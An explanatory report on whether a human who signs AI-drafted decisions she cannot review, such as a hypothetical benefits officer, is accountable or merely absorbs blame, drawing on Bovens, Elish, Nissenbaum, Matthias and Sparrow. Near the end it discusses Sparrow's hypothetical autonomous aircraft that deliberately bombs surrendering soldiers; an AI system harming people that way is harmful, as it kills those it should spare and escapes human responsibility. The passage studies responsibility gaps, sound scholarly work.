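# Accountability for decisions the signer cannot review: giving an account versus absorbing blame

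## What accountability means, and when a signer cannot review a decision

Accountability is a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. The word grew out of bookkeeping. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it back to 1085, when William I of England required property holders in his realm to give a count of what they owned. The relationship has since reversed, and citizens now call the authorities to account.

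Modern organisations often attach this duty to a signature. A refusal of benefits, a prescription or a payment takes effect only once a particular person, the signer, has approved it, and she must then answer for it. This arrangement makes sense as long as the signer can review what she signs, which means examining a decision closely enough to tell whether it is good or bad. Software and large bureaucracies now produce many decisions too fast, too opaquely or with too much skill for her to do that. She still signs and can still be penalised for a bad decision, but she may no longer have an explanation to give. Scholars of law, philosophy and public administration disagree about whether such a signer is accountable in any sense beyond being a convenient person to punish.

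### Bovens's seven elements

Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, was writing about the European Union, where critics complained of accountability deficits without agreeing on what would count as one. He thought the word had become like "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given official is subject to accountability at all. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) he later named the two uses he was trying to separate. As a virtue, accountability is a term of praise for officials who act openly and fairly. As a mechanism, which is the sense relevant to the signer's problem, it is an arrangement under which somebody can call an official to account afterwards, whatever the official's character.

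Bovens counts a relationship as accountability only when it has all seven of these elements:

1. There is an actor and a forum. The actor gives the account and may be a person or an organisation. The forum receives it, and may be a superior, a minister, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. It need not be the body that gave the actor power in the first place, and courts usually are not.
2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. This can be formal, as when an official has to appear in court, or informal, as with a press conference. An actor can even take it on voluntarily by commissioning an audit.
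3. The actor has to explain and justify. Facts about tasks, outcomes and procedures are the usual start, and after a failure the forum will often want reasons too. Propaganda does not count, and neither do instructions to the general public.
4. The account concerns the actor's conduct, which might be a matter of spending, of legality or of fair procedure. It comes after the fact.
5. The forum can pose questions. It can challenge the information as inadequate or the conduct as illegitimate.
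6. The forum can pass judgement, for instance by approving an annual account or publicly condemning what an official did.
7. The actor may face consequences. These run from fines and criminal penalties to a call for resignation or a ruined reputation, and they include rewards.

Bovens chose the word "may" deliberately, because he requires that a sanction be possible but not that anyone impose it. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, but Bovens argues that without a possible sanction the actor is only supplying information and commits to nothing by doing so. If a sanction had to be imposed, however, a minister whose defence convinced parliament would not have been accountable, even though the procedure exists partly to allow a successful defence. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", because many ombudsmen obtain redress without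 any formal power to punish, and forums often approve of what they hear.

Openness alone does not meet the definition either. Bovens treats freedom of information as a precondition of accountability, since a forum needs information to examine, but publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. An agency could post every decision letter on its website, with the time each signer spent on it, and go years without anyone demanding an explanation.

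### Explaining and being held responsible

In *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) divide Bovens's definition of accountability into giving an explanation and being held responsible. By being held responsible, they mean facing the forum's reactions, which can be moral (blame, lost respect or a demand for an apology) or legal (compensation, a legal order or punishment). Praise also counts. They observe that writers on the ethics of AI often give priority to explanation.

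Explaining a harm and being held responsible for it can fall to different people. After an accident, an employee may have to give evidence in court while the employer has the legal duty to compensate the victim. Porter and colleagues expect such separations with AI too, partly because more people typically have something to explain than would be held responsible. Knowing how a harm came about is often necessary for deciding whom to hold responsible, but it is not sufficient. Under strict liability, which does not require fault, a defendant may have to pay without justifying anything. There are also different kinds of explanation, such as describing a decision, tracing its causes and justifying it.

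The article is concerned in large part with people who explain a great deal and never face the consequences. A signer who cannot review a decision has the opposite problem, facing the consequences without being able to explain the decision. An engineer at the company that built the software might be able to explain part of the decision yet face no consequences. The article is a short conceptual comment and does not settle whether such a split is acceptable, but it does clarify the question, which is whether there can be accountability when one person explains and another bears the consequences, or whether the same person must do both.

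### Answerability, blame, liability and scapegoating

The explaining half of accountability rests on answerability, which means owing reasons for one's conduct to someone entitled to ask for them. In the terms of Duff's *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018), one answers to a person who has the standing to call one to account. Curiosity about a refused claim does not give a passer-by that standing.

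An earlier article, Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), illustrates answerability with a damaged car. A driver hits your parked car and tells you so. You would expect an explanation before you blamed anyone, and there might be a good one, such as a small boy running into the road or the steering failing despite conscientious maintenance. A driver with such an answer escapes blame but still has to give it, and one who shrugged and walked off would deserve criticism for that alone. Duff concludes that answerability creates a presumption of blame, which an adequate answer defeats. A signer who cannot review a decision resembles a driver who has to answer for the dent but could not see the road, so the presumption may stand against her even when the decision was reasonable.

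Blame means holding someone to be at fault, with the resentment, censure or punishment that goes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets aside a merely causal sense, in which a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour. It also reports a long dispute over whether blame proper is a judgement, an emotion, a change in one's attitudes or a form of protest. For signers, the conditions for blame matter more than its psychology, and on the common analysis that Duff describes, those conditions are control and knowledge. Someone knocked into a vase by a running child is not to blame for breaking it, because he lacked control. Someone who opens a door and hits a vase that nobody could have expected behind it is not to blame either, because he lacked knowledge. A signer has some control, since she can usually withhold her signature, but she may know very little about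 what she is signing.

Liability here means legal exposure to a burden such as damages or a penalty, with or without fault. For example, an employer who has to compensate the victim of an employee's negligence is liable even if the employer is blameless. Porter and colleagues also limit the word to law, whereas Duff extends it to moral blame.

Scapegoating is blaming one person in a way that spares others who had more control. The name comes from Leviticus, where Aaron confesses the sins of Israel over a goat and banishes it to the desert. Yeager (2019), in *The Temptations of Scapegoating*, writes that scapegoats "overpay for their part in harm-causing events". Some of the scapegoats in the article are wholly innocent, like the postal worker whom a corrupt detective framed for murder. Others contributed to the harm but bear far more than their share of the blame, which is more likely to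 happen to a signer. Yeager counts the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs as a safeguard, because it stops employers from escaping liability by blaming their employees. Blame absorption, by contrast, means bearing blame or penalties for a decision one could neither evaluate nor explain, whether or not anyone else goes free. Elish calls the human who takes the blame in this way when an automated system fails a "moral crumple zone".

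The word "accountability" can mislead because some philosophers use it to mean exposure to blame, which public administration treats as only one part of accountability. For Gary Watson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, accountability involves the demands people make of one another and their adverse response to anyone who fails to comply, which immediately raises questions of fairness. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) separates accountability from answerability altogether and holds that to call someone to account "is precisely to sanction that person". A signer who took a deserved penalty in silence could be accountable in that sense but not in Bovens's.

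Philosophers disagree about whether explaining one's conduct can be separated from facing consequences for it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had contrasted a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every year with one who has affairs. The first only disappoints her, while the second earns her fury. Smith answers that both husbands are responsible in the same way, for conduct that others can ask them to justify, and that the wife's fury reflects only how much more serious the second husband's failing is. If Smith is right, blaming someone presupposes that it makes sense to ask them for reasons, so the consequences cannot be separated from the explaining.

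In everyday speech, "accountability" can have an even harsher meaning. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, quote Kaler on a "purely coercive" variety, in which calling people accountable means only that somebody can punish them. They regard enforcement without reporting and oversight as a substitute for the full accountability relationship. The rest of this report uses "accountability" only in Bovens's sense.

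### A benefits officer with 400 refusals

In a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system drafts refusals, and an officer must approve each one before it takes effect. She receives 400 drafts in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she never pauses. To review a draft properly, she has to go through the claimant's file, check the evidence against the rules and test the draft's reasons, which takes 40 minutes. At that pace she can finish 12 a day, or 3 per cent of what she signs.

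Three easily confused obstacles could prevent this officer from doing a real review. The plainest is lack of time, which the agency could fix with more officers or fewer refusals. Reading all 400 drafts properly would take about 267 hours, so the agency would need 34 officers instead of one, or it would have to issue far fewer refusals. It may be unable to afford either change, but nothing about the decisions themselves prevents an officer from reviewing them.

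Withheld information can also prevent a signer from reviewing a decision. Suppose the officer has her 40 minutes, but her screen shows only the draft and a risk score. The medical report is in another department's database, and the software company treats its criteria as a trade secret. More time would not help her, but access to the file would, as would a contract requiring the company to disclose how the system weighs a claim. Disclosure is impossible, however, when nobody has the information, for example when the company's own engineers cannot explain why the system scored a claim as it did.

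The remaining obstacle is competence. Suppose the officer has the whole file, all the company's information, and unlimited time. The refusal rests on a forecast drawn from patterns across many thousands of earlier claims, and she still cannot tell whether that forecast is sound. Training can extend what she is able to judge, and the agency might replace her with a statistician or a doctor. But a new signer helps only if some human can judge the matter. Where the system assesses such claims better than anyone the agency could hire or train, better working conditions do not remove the obstacle.

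The 72 seconds therefore do not show that signers of machine-made decisions can never be accountable. An overloaded officer, or one from whom the agency withholds information, has an obvious complaint against the managers who arranged her work, and the remedy is to arrange it differently. Whether signers can be accountable becomes a separate question from how their work is arranged only when they have plenty of time and information but lack the competence to review the decision.

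### The officer before a tribunal

Suppose one of the refusals was wrong. The claimant appeals, and a tribunal asks the officer to account for it. The table compares the officer's situation with Bovens's elements, first on an ordinary day and then with every obstacle removed except the limit of her competence.

| Element | With 72 seconds a draft | With unlimited time and full information, but beyond her competence |
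|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | Present | Present |
| Obligation | Present: she signed | Present: she signed |
| Explaining and justifying | Fails: she can say only that she approved a draft | Fails on the merits, though she can describe the file |
| Her conduct | In part: the signing was hers, the reasoning was not | In part, for the same reason |
| Questions | In form only | In form only, once they reach the merits |
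| Judgement | The tribunal can judge the refusal, but not by her reasons | The same, if the tribunal is itself competent |
| Possible consequences | Present | Present |

The officer fails outright only at explaining and justifying decisions, and whether she still counts as accountable depends largely on how one reads Bovens. His definition asks for an obligation to explain, and people can have obligations they cannot meet, as a bankrupt does. On that reading, the officer is in a real accountability relationship but performs badly in it. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) sets a stricter test. The parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and those who owe the account must be able to give it. If they systematically cannot, there is an accountability gap. The stricter test seems to fit the officer's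 case better, because a bankrupt could once have paid, whereas the agency gives her duties knowing from the outset that she will fail to meet them 97 times in a hundred.

Her conduct is harder to account for. Signing was her own act, and she can tell the tribunal how many drafts she had that day, how long she spent on this one and why she did not decline to sign it, but she cannot defend the refusal it contained. Bovens allows people to account for what others have done. Under ministerial responsibility, for example, a minister answers to parliament for a whole department and then questions the officials below. But a minister can send for the file and weigh the officials' reasons. An officer at the limit of her competence could also ask for reasons, but she would be no better able to judge them than the draft.

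The result also depends on the forum. The officer can give a satisfactory account to a manager whose standard is the daily quota, since she received 400 drafts and signed 400, but she can give the claimant almost none. Lechterman describes the same pattern at the World Bank, which Grant and Keohane found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it and remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An agency can therefore truthfully report that its officers are accountable even when nobody can tell the claimant why the money stopped.

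### Five views of the signer

Before the claimant and the tribunal, then, the officer keeps the obligation and the exposure to consequences and loses most of what should connect them. Five views compete over how to describe her:

- The signer only absorbs blame: she has no account to give, and her signature serves mainly to supply someone to punish.
- No one can be responsible: a machine can cause harm for which no human meets the conditions of responsibility (a responsibility gap), and a signature does not change that.
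- The signer answers for the choice to rely: she cannot justify the refusal, but she can justify, or fail to justify, putting her name to the output of a system she could not check.
- One can owe an answer without being at fault: a person who causes a harm that she had a duty to guard against owes an answer for it even if nobody could fairly blame her.
- Bearing the consequences is enough: a signer who stands to pay when things go wrong does what accountability is for, whether or not she can explain anything.

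## The view that the signer only absorbs blame

Suppose the managers of the benefits agency know that an officer can review at most 12 drafts a day, but require her to sign 400 anyway. Her signature cannot improve most of those refusals, but it gives claimants, tribunals and newspapers a name. On the harshest view, the main use of such signatures is to settle who will take the blame before anyone has made a mistake, which is a form of scapegoating.

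### How blame reaches the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish provides the best-known support for this view. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that the human operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the moral and legal blame for a failure.

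Elish writes that a human operator can come to absorb blame accidentally or intentionally, through the structure of a system and the way the press reports accidents, and that operators tend to become "liability sponges". The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a summary of an earlier version of her paper, uses stronger wording, saying that the human may become a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The pattern predates AI. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of autopilots and cruise control and found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of what humans had done.

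Elish's closest example to a signature is Tesla's 2015 proposal to require drivers to "sign off" on automatic lane changes by clicking the turn signal. Her main evidence, though, comes from two accidents in which the operators had much more to do than click a turn signal.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

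No indicator in the control room showed the position of those closed valves. The operators also could not read the cooling water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that the system had too much water, when it had too little, and switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

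Elish accepts that the workers and operators contributed to the accident and made it worse, but she objects that many accounts of it stopped there. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error", and an Associated Press story on the regulator's report mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and workers had instructions to cut corners when testing the valves to save time and money.

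The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems and recommended more attention to how people and machines interact. But early in its report, it concluded that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Twenty years later, a journalist in a television documentary still said that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had left the pumps alone. Such statements preserve confidence in the technology because they include the pumps as equipment that worked but omit the missing water gauge.

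### Air France 447

An Airbus A330's computers normally override any pilot command that would make the aircraft stall. If a sensor fails, the pilots may get control back without that protection. This happened on 1 June 2009 to Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although pilots recover from a stall by pushing it down. He had spent most of his flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly.

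The cockpit made the mistake harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, but it reached 41. At that extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

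French investigators attributed the crash to several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and responses, but American headlines were mostly about the pilots. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also points to rules that predated the crash. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a failure then arises in the interaction between the pilot and the automation, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. These rules are her best evidence that people can arrange blame in advance,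 because they do not depend on what journalists wrote after the crash. She does not conclude that pilots should do without automation, which she credits with making air travel much safer.

The French courts eventually distributed the blame differently. On 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000 on each, according to the court's summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Each fine came to less than €1,000 per person killed. Investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019, and a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found errors of imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

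The appeal judges rejected the defence that the pilots' faults alone had caused the crash. In *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), they faulted Airbus for underrating the seriousness of the sensor failure, being slow to inform airlines and not displaying a message that explained the failure to the crew. They faulted Air France for inadequate training and for neglecting its own crews' reports of similar icing in 2008 and 2009. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", though the court's list describes each fault as an indirect but certain contribution. The French pilots' union SNPL, in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), welcomed the judgment as an essential step in recognising who was responsible. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction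 contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions.

The conviction shows that a court with enough time and documents can move the blame elsewhere, as this one did after seventeen years. It does not refute Elish, who limited her claim to cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in America, and expected moral crumple zones to form immediately after a publicised accident.

Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and partly because they had no way of knowing about the fault. Their total ignorance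 seems to have protected them, whereas the pilots were blamed partly because they could have known better. A signer may know as little as those technicians about whether an output is right, but she is less likely to be protected, because people take a signature as evidence that somebody checked.

### Why everyone else is hard to find

Elish describes who absorbs responsibility when it goes missing, but refers to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for why it does. In 1996, Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the barriers for machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data.

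One barrier is the problem of many hands, a phrase that NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* credits to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. Separate teams write parts of a program, which depends on other programs and on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds more hands, because different groups may frame the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it, often starting from a model that another company built for general use. Nissenbaum observed that the most visible cause of a mishap is often not where people made the decisions, and a signature is a highly visible cause. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge, so the problem of many hands does not prove that nobody besides the signer is responsible.

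Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Nissenbaum used the word for errors in modelling and design as well as in coding. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some error is normal. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy, whose developers can present each mistake as expected. If 94 per cent of the benefits agency's refusals were correct, the officer would sign 24 wrong ones a day, and the developers could still truthfully report that the system was performing to specification.

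People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, although a computer, like a bullet, cannot bear moral blame. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies assert strong property rights over their products, but disclaim liability in their terms of service and cite trade secrets when outside auditors ask to inspect them. Cooper and colleagues describe a variation they call "the human user as scapegoat", in which a manufacturer blames the user for misusing a system whose proper use was unclear. They give accidents with Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

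Blaming the computer and blaming its user both draw attention away from the people who designed, bought and deployed the system. Nissenbaum worried that nobody would step forward to answer for the harm. A compulsory signature can hide that problem because it guarantees that somebody will step forward, even if the signer has the least to explain.

### Laundering a decision through a signature

An organisation can also use an intermediary to avoid explaining itself. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this "agency laundering", by analogy with mixing illicit cash into legitimate income. They imagine the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a field of study. She could do it herself, but to avoid angering its supporters, she appoints a committee she knows will vote her way and then tells critics that the committee decided. They can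 ask her why she delegated the decision, but not why she wanted to abolish the field.

A person or organisation launders its agency, on their definition, when all of the following hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some domain.
2. It ensures that some process, person or entity has a causal role in that domain.
3. It ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that process, person or entity does.
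4. It thereby obscures the extent of its own causal role.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

One of their real cases is the Houston school district, which rated teachers with a company's proprietary formula based on pupils' test scores. Over the first three years, the district removed 20 to 25 per cent of the teachers the formula rated ineffective. Teachers could not audit their scores, and the district would not correct an error for one teacher because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district gave dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they lost their jobs.

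Software was the intermediary in Houston, but the definition also allows for a person, and a benefits officer fits it well. The agency is responsible for benefits. It gives her a part in causing each refusal and presents her approval as human judgement, which draws attention away from its own choice of software and quota. Claimants who want an explanation have to ask her, and she cannot provide one.

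Not every delegation of this kind is laundering. Rubel and colleagues describe a second chair who appoints a committee out of a sincere belief in democratic governance, while knowing how it will vote. She isn't laundering, because she only has to account for appointing the committee. Similarly, an agency could tell claimants that its officers spend 72 seconds on each draft and check little beyond names and dates, and defend that policy in public. The policy might be terrible, but the agency would be accounting for it. A signature is therefore laundering when the signer pretends that it stands for a review.

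Signers can launder their agency too. Rubel and colleagues discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer-generated score of his risk of reoffending. They think a judge who endorsed such a score without other reasons would be laundering their agency. The state's supreme court guarded against this by requiring judges to support any use of the scores with independent factors. That remedy suits judges because they can form their own view of a defendant, but it would not help an officer who cannot form a view of the forecast.

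### The argument in premises

The case against the signature can be put as a short argument:

1. To be accountable for a decision, a person must be able to explain and justify it.
2. To justify a decision, she needs reasons whose soundness she can assess.
3. The signer cannot assess the reasons for the decision she signs.
4. Therefore she cannot give an account of it, and only the consequences remain.

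If people with more control over the decision escape blame, the signer is a scapegoat. If the managers knew this would happen when they designed her job, they arranged the scapegoating in advance.

The opening premise follows Lechterman's stricter test rather than Bovens's wording. The premise's weak point is the word "decision", because the officer may have good reasons for signing even if she has none for refusing the claim.

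The premise about assessable reasons is plausible because a forum can ask questions. The officer could read the draft's reasons aloud to the tribunal, but she could not answer if someone asked why the system had given so little weight to a doctor's letter. If she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, the tribunal might as well read the draft itself. But the premise as stated would also disqualify a judge who relies on a pathologist. People often justify decisions with reasons they cannot fully assess, provided they have grounds for trusting the source. The argument therefore needs a more careful premise about when such reasons are good enough.

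The premise that the signer cannot assess the reasons is fully true only when no available human could judge the matter, because better working conditions would remove the other obstacles. Rubel and colleagues similarly count a person as having access to information if she could obtain it under reasonable conditions. In the Air France case, the appeal judges thought better information and training would have allowed the crew to react properly.

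The conclusion is also slightly too strong. The officer can still tell the tribunal about her working conditions, and her account may lead it to the people who had more control. Air France's crews had reported icing incidents before the crash, and the court convicted the airline partly for handling those reports poorly.

### Consent and partial control

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that nobody forced the officer to take the job. She knew it involved signing refusals, she is paid for it, and she can resign. People also take on risks for money elsewhere, as insurers do.

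Consent and pay may well justify making her bear a cost, but they cannot put her at fault or give her reasons for the decisions she signs. If the agency paid her an extra £10,000 a year to take the blame, she would still be a liability sponge. The objection treats liability as the whole of responsibility, a conflation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes as frequent. She also consented only to what she understood. Someone who applied for a job reviewing decisions did not agree to approve one every 72 seconds. For self-driving cars, MIT Technology Review reports, Elish suggests that regulators consider whether the role they give safety drivers is reasonable.

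The objection does establish that an officer who knows she cannot check the drafts, and signs them for years without protest, may be at fault. But her fault would be going along with a bad arrangement, as her managers also did, and it would be the same whether or not a particular refusal turned out to be wrong. Accepting the role might also commit her to answering for its results even when she is not at fault, but that would not mean she deserves blame.

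A more damaging objection is that control comes in degrees. The operators at Three Mile Island switched off the pumps. By Elish's own account, the pilots of flight 447 had enough information to react, and recovery was still easy in theory when the aircraft was above 30,000 feet. If partial control justifies partial blame, the operators and pilots deserved some, and so does an officer who can withhold her signature.

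Critics of the signature should accept this, because it is compatible with their complaint. They can say that the officer takes too much of the blame, as Yeager's scapegoats "overpay", without saying that she deserves none. To apportion blame fairly, a forum has to work out what everyone else contributed. That is difficult when many people were involved, and reporters rarely attempt it in early headlines. The officer may also have less control than she appears to. If she signed only the drafts she had reviewed, she would block 97 per cent of the agency's refusals, and few employees could do that and keep their jobs. She could withhold her signature from only a few drafts, but she would not know which ones to choose.

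Even when the officer catches an error, she may get little credit. A writer on AIhub argues that people in this position continually do corrective work that prevents failures, and that others credit the AI for the resulting reliability. The errors she caught would then improve the system's record, but she would still be held responsible for the ones she missed.

### Unfair blame and missing accounts

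Elish's claim is about who actually gets blamed. Her evidence is headlines, official reports and regulations, mostly from two famous accidents, and she says that moral crumple zones do not appear in every automated system. Two selected cases can show that something happens and how, but not how often. More recent accidents and experiments on blame are better evidence for that. The claim that a signer can never be accountable for a decision they cannot review is much stronger. It concerns what the signer can explain, so examples of unfair blame cannot prove it.

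Elish's cases even give some reason to doubt it. The operators at Three Mile Island could explain that they had switched off the pumps because the tank from which they had to judge the water level was full. They could assess that reason for themselves, and it was a good one, of the kind that defeats the presumption of blame in Duff's example of the damaged car. The pilots of flight 447 died, but had they survived, investigators could have questioned them about every movement of the controls. Such operators need a forum that takes their explanation seriously, but that would not be enough for an officer at the limit of her competence.

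Moving blame to the people with more control, as the Paris judges did, is therefore only a partial remedy. The benefits agency could compensate every claimant it wrongly refused, publicly blame its own managers and promise never to punish its officers. The officers would then no longer absorb anyone's blame, but a claimant who asked why the forecast had gone against her would still get no answer from the officer who signed.

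## The view that no one can be responsible

Anyone who moves the blame from the officer to her managers assumes that one of them deserves it. Suppose a tribunal questions everyone involved in a wrong refusal and finds that the managers bought software that had done well in trials, the developers trained it competently, and none of them could have known it would misjudge this claim. On the second view of the signer, it may be that nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, even if someone signed the refusal.

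Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey article, defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel somebody should bear and how much the leading theories allow them to assign. A gap can therefore remain even when several people are partly responsible. A storm that destroys a house does not create a gap, because nobody can reasonably expect to find a culprit, even if the owner wants one. Gaps can also arise without computers. When a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people, the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

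### The control and knowledge conditions

The argument for gaps rests on the two conditions for blame that Duff illustrated with a broken vase. Under the control condition, a person is responsible for something only if she could choose freely between suitable alternatives and her choice affected what happened. The knowledge condition also requires that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. A driver who never has his brakes checked, for example, cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know they were worn.

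Someone who sees a landslide coming has knowledge but no control. The benefits officer has control but not knowledge, because she can reject any draft but cannot tell which ones to reject. Some theories also require that a responsible agent be able to tell right from wrong, which is why people rarely consider blaming the software.

### Matthias on machines that learn in use

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, and an operator who follows it takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes neither is responsible, and society bears the loss. For example, radio signals take 20 minutes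 to travel from Earth to Mars, so nobody would blame a technician whose remote-controlled vehicle fell into a hole there during a sandstorm.

Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings.
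3. Its makers therefore did not write the rules on which it acts, and cannot check them for errors.
4. Its operators cannot supervise it either, because it has more information than they do or works too fast.
5. So for a growing class of machine actions, neither makers nor operators have enough control to be responsible.
6. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

The third step depends on how developers build these systems. A traditional programmer writes every line, so every error is hers, and she can find and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so developers can only test it and watch how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and if it keeps learning while in use, it has to make mistakes there to improve. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to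 the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait.

In a footnote, Matthias discusses a case very close to the signer's, in which software diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He dismisses as impossible the idea that a human expert could verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, because if every machine could have such an expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He did not consider that an organisation could, much more cheaply, hire someone to assume responsibility without verifying anything, which is the benefits officer's job for 97 per cent of her drafts.

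The argument is weakest where Matthias sets aside what people did before the machine acted. He grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate matter. His critics disagree, and reply that someone answers for choosing to rely on the machine. Matthias later put more emphasis on powerful people and companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap would mean taking on large technology companies, as well as wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This seems closer to saying that some responsible people escape the consequences than that no one is responsible.

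### Sparrow on programmer, commander and machine

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin. He considers three candidates for who might be responsible.

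The programmer would be responsible if she had been negligent, but she may not have been. She may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming her to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

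The commander seems a better candidate, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and that at some point blaming the commander becomes unfair.

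The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move people to sympathy or remorse. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but that would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in this sense. A robot that could suffer this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person in danger. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, challenges Sparrow's argument by defending the punishment of robots, but that would be little help to a signer who works with today's software.

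Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

He also considered whether human approval would solve the problem. The manager of a large US Army robotics programme assured him that a person would approve any use of lethal force, and Sparrow agreed that this would work in the short to medium term. But he expected the safeguard to weaken as combat became too fast for people. Approval might also fail while people were still giving it. A fighter pilot can decide whether to fire, but an AI may already have turned the radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the icon is wrong, but does not settle the question.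 The benefits officer is in much the same position, though she usually has longer to decide and is not in physical danger.

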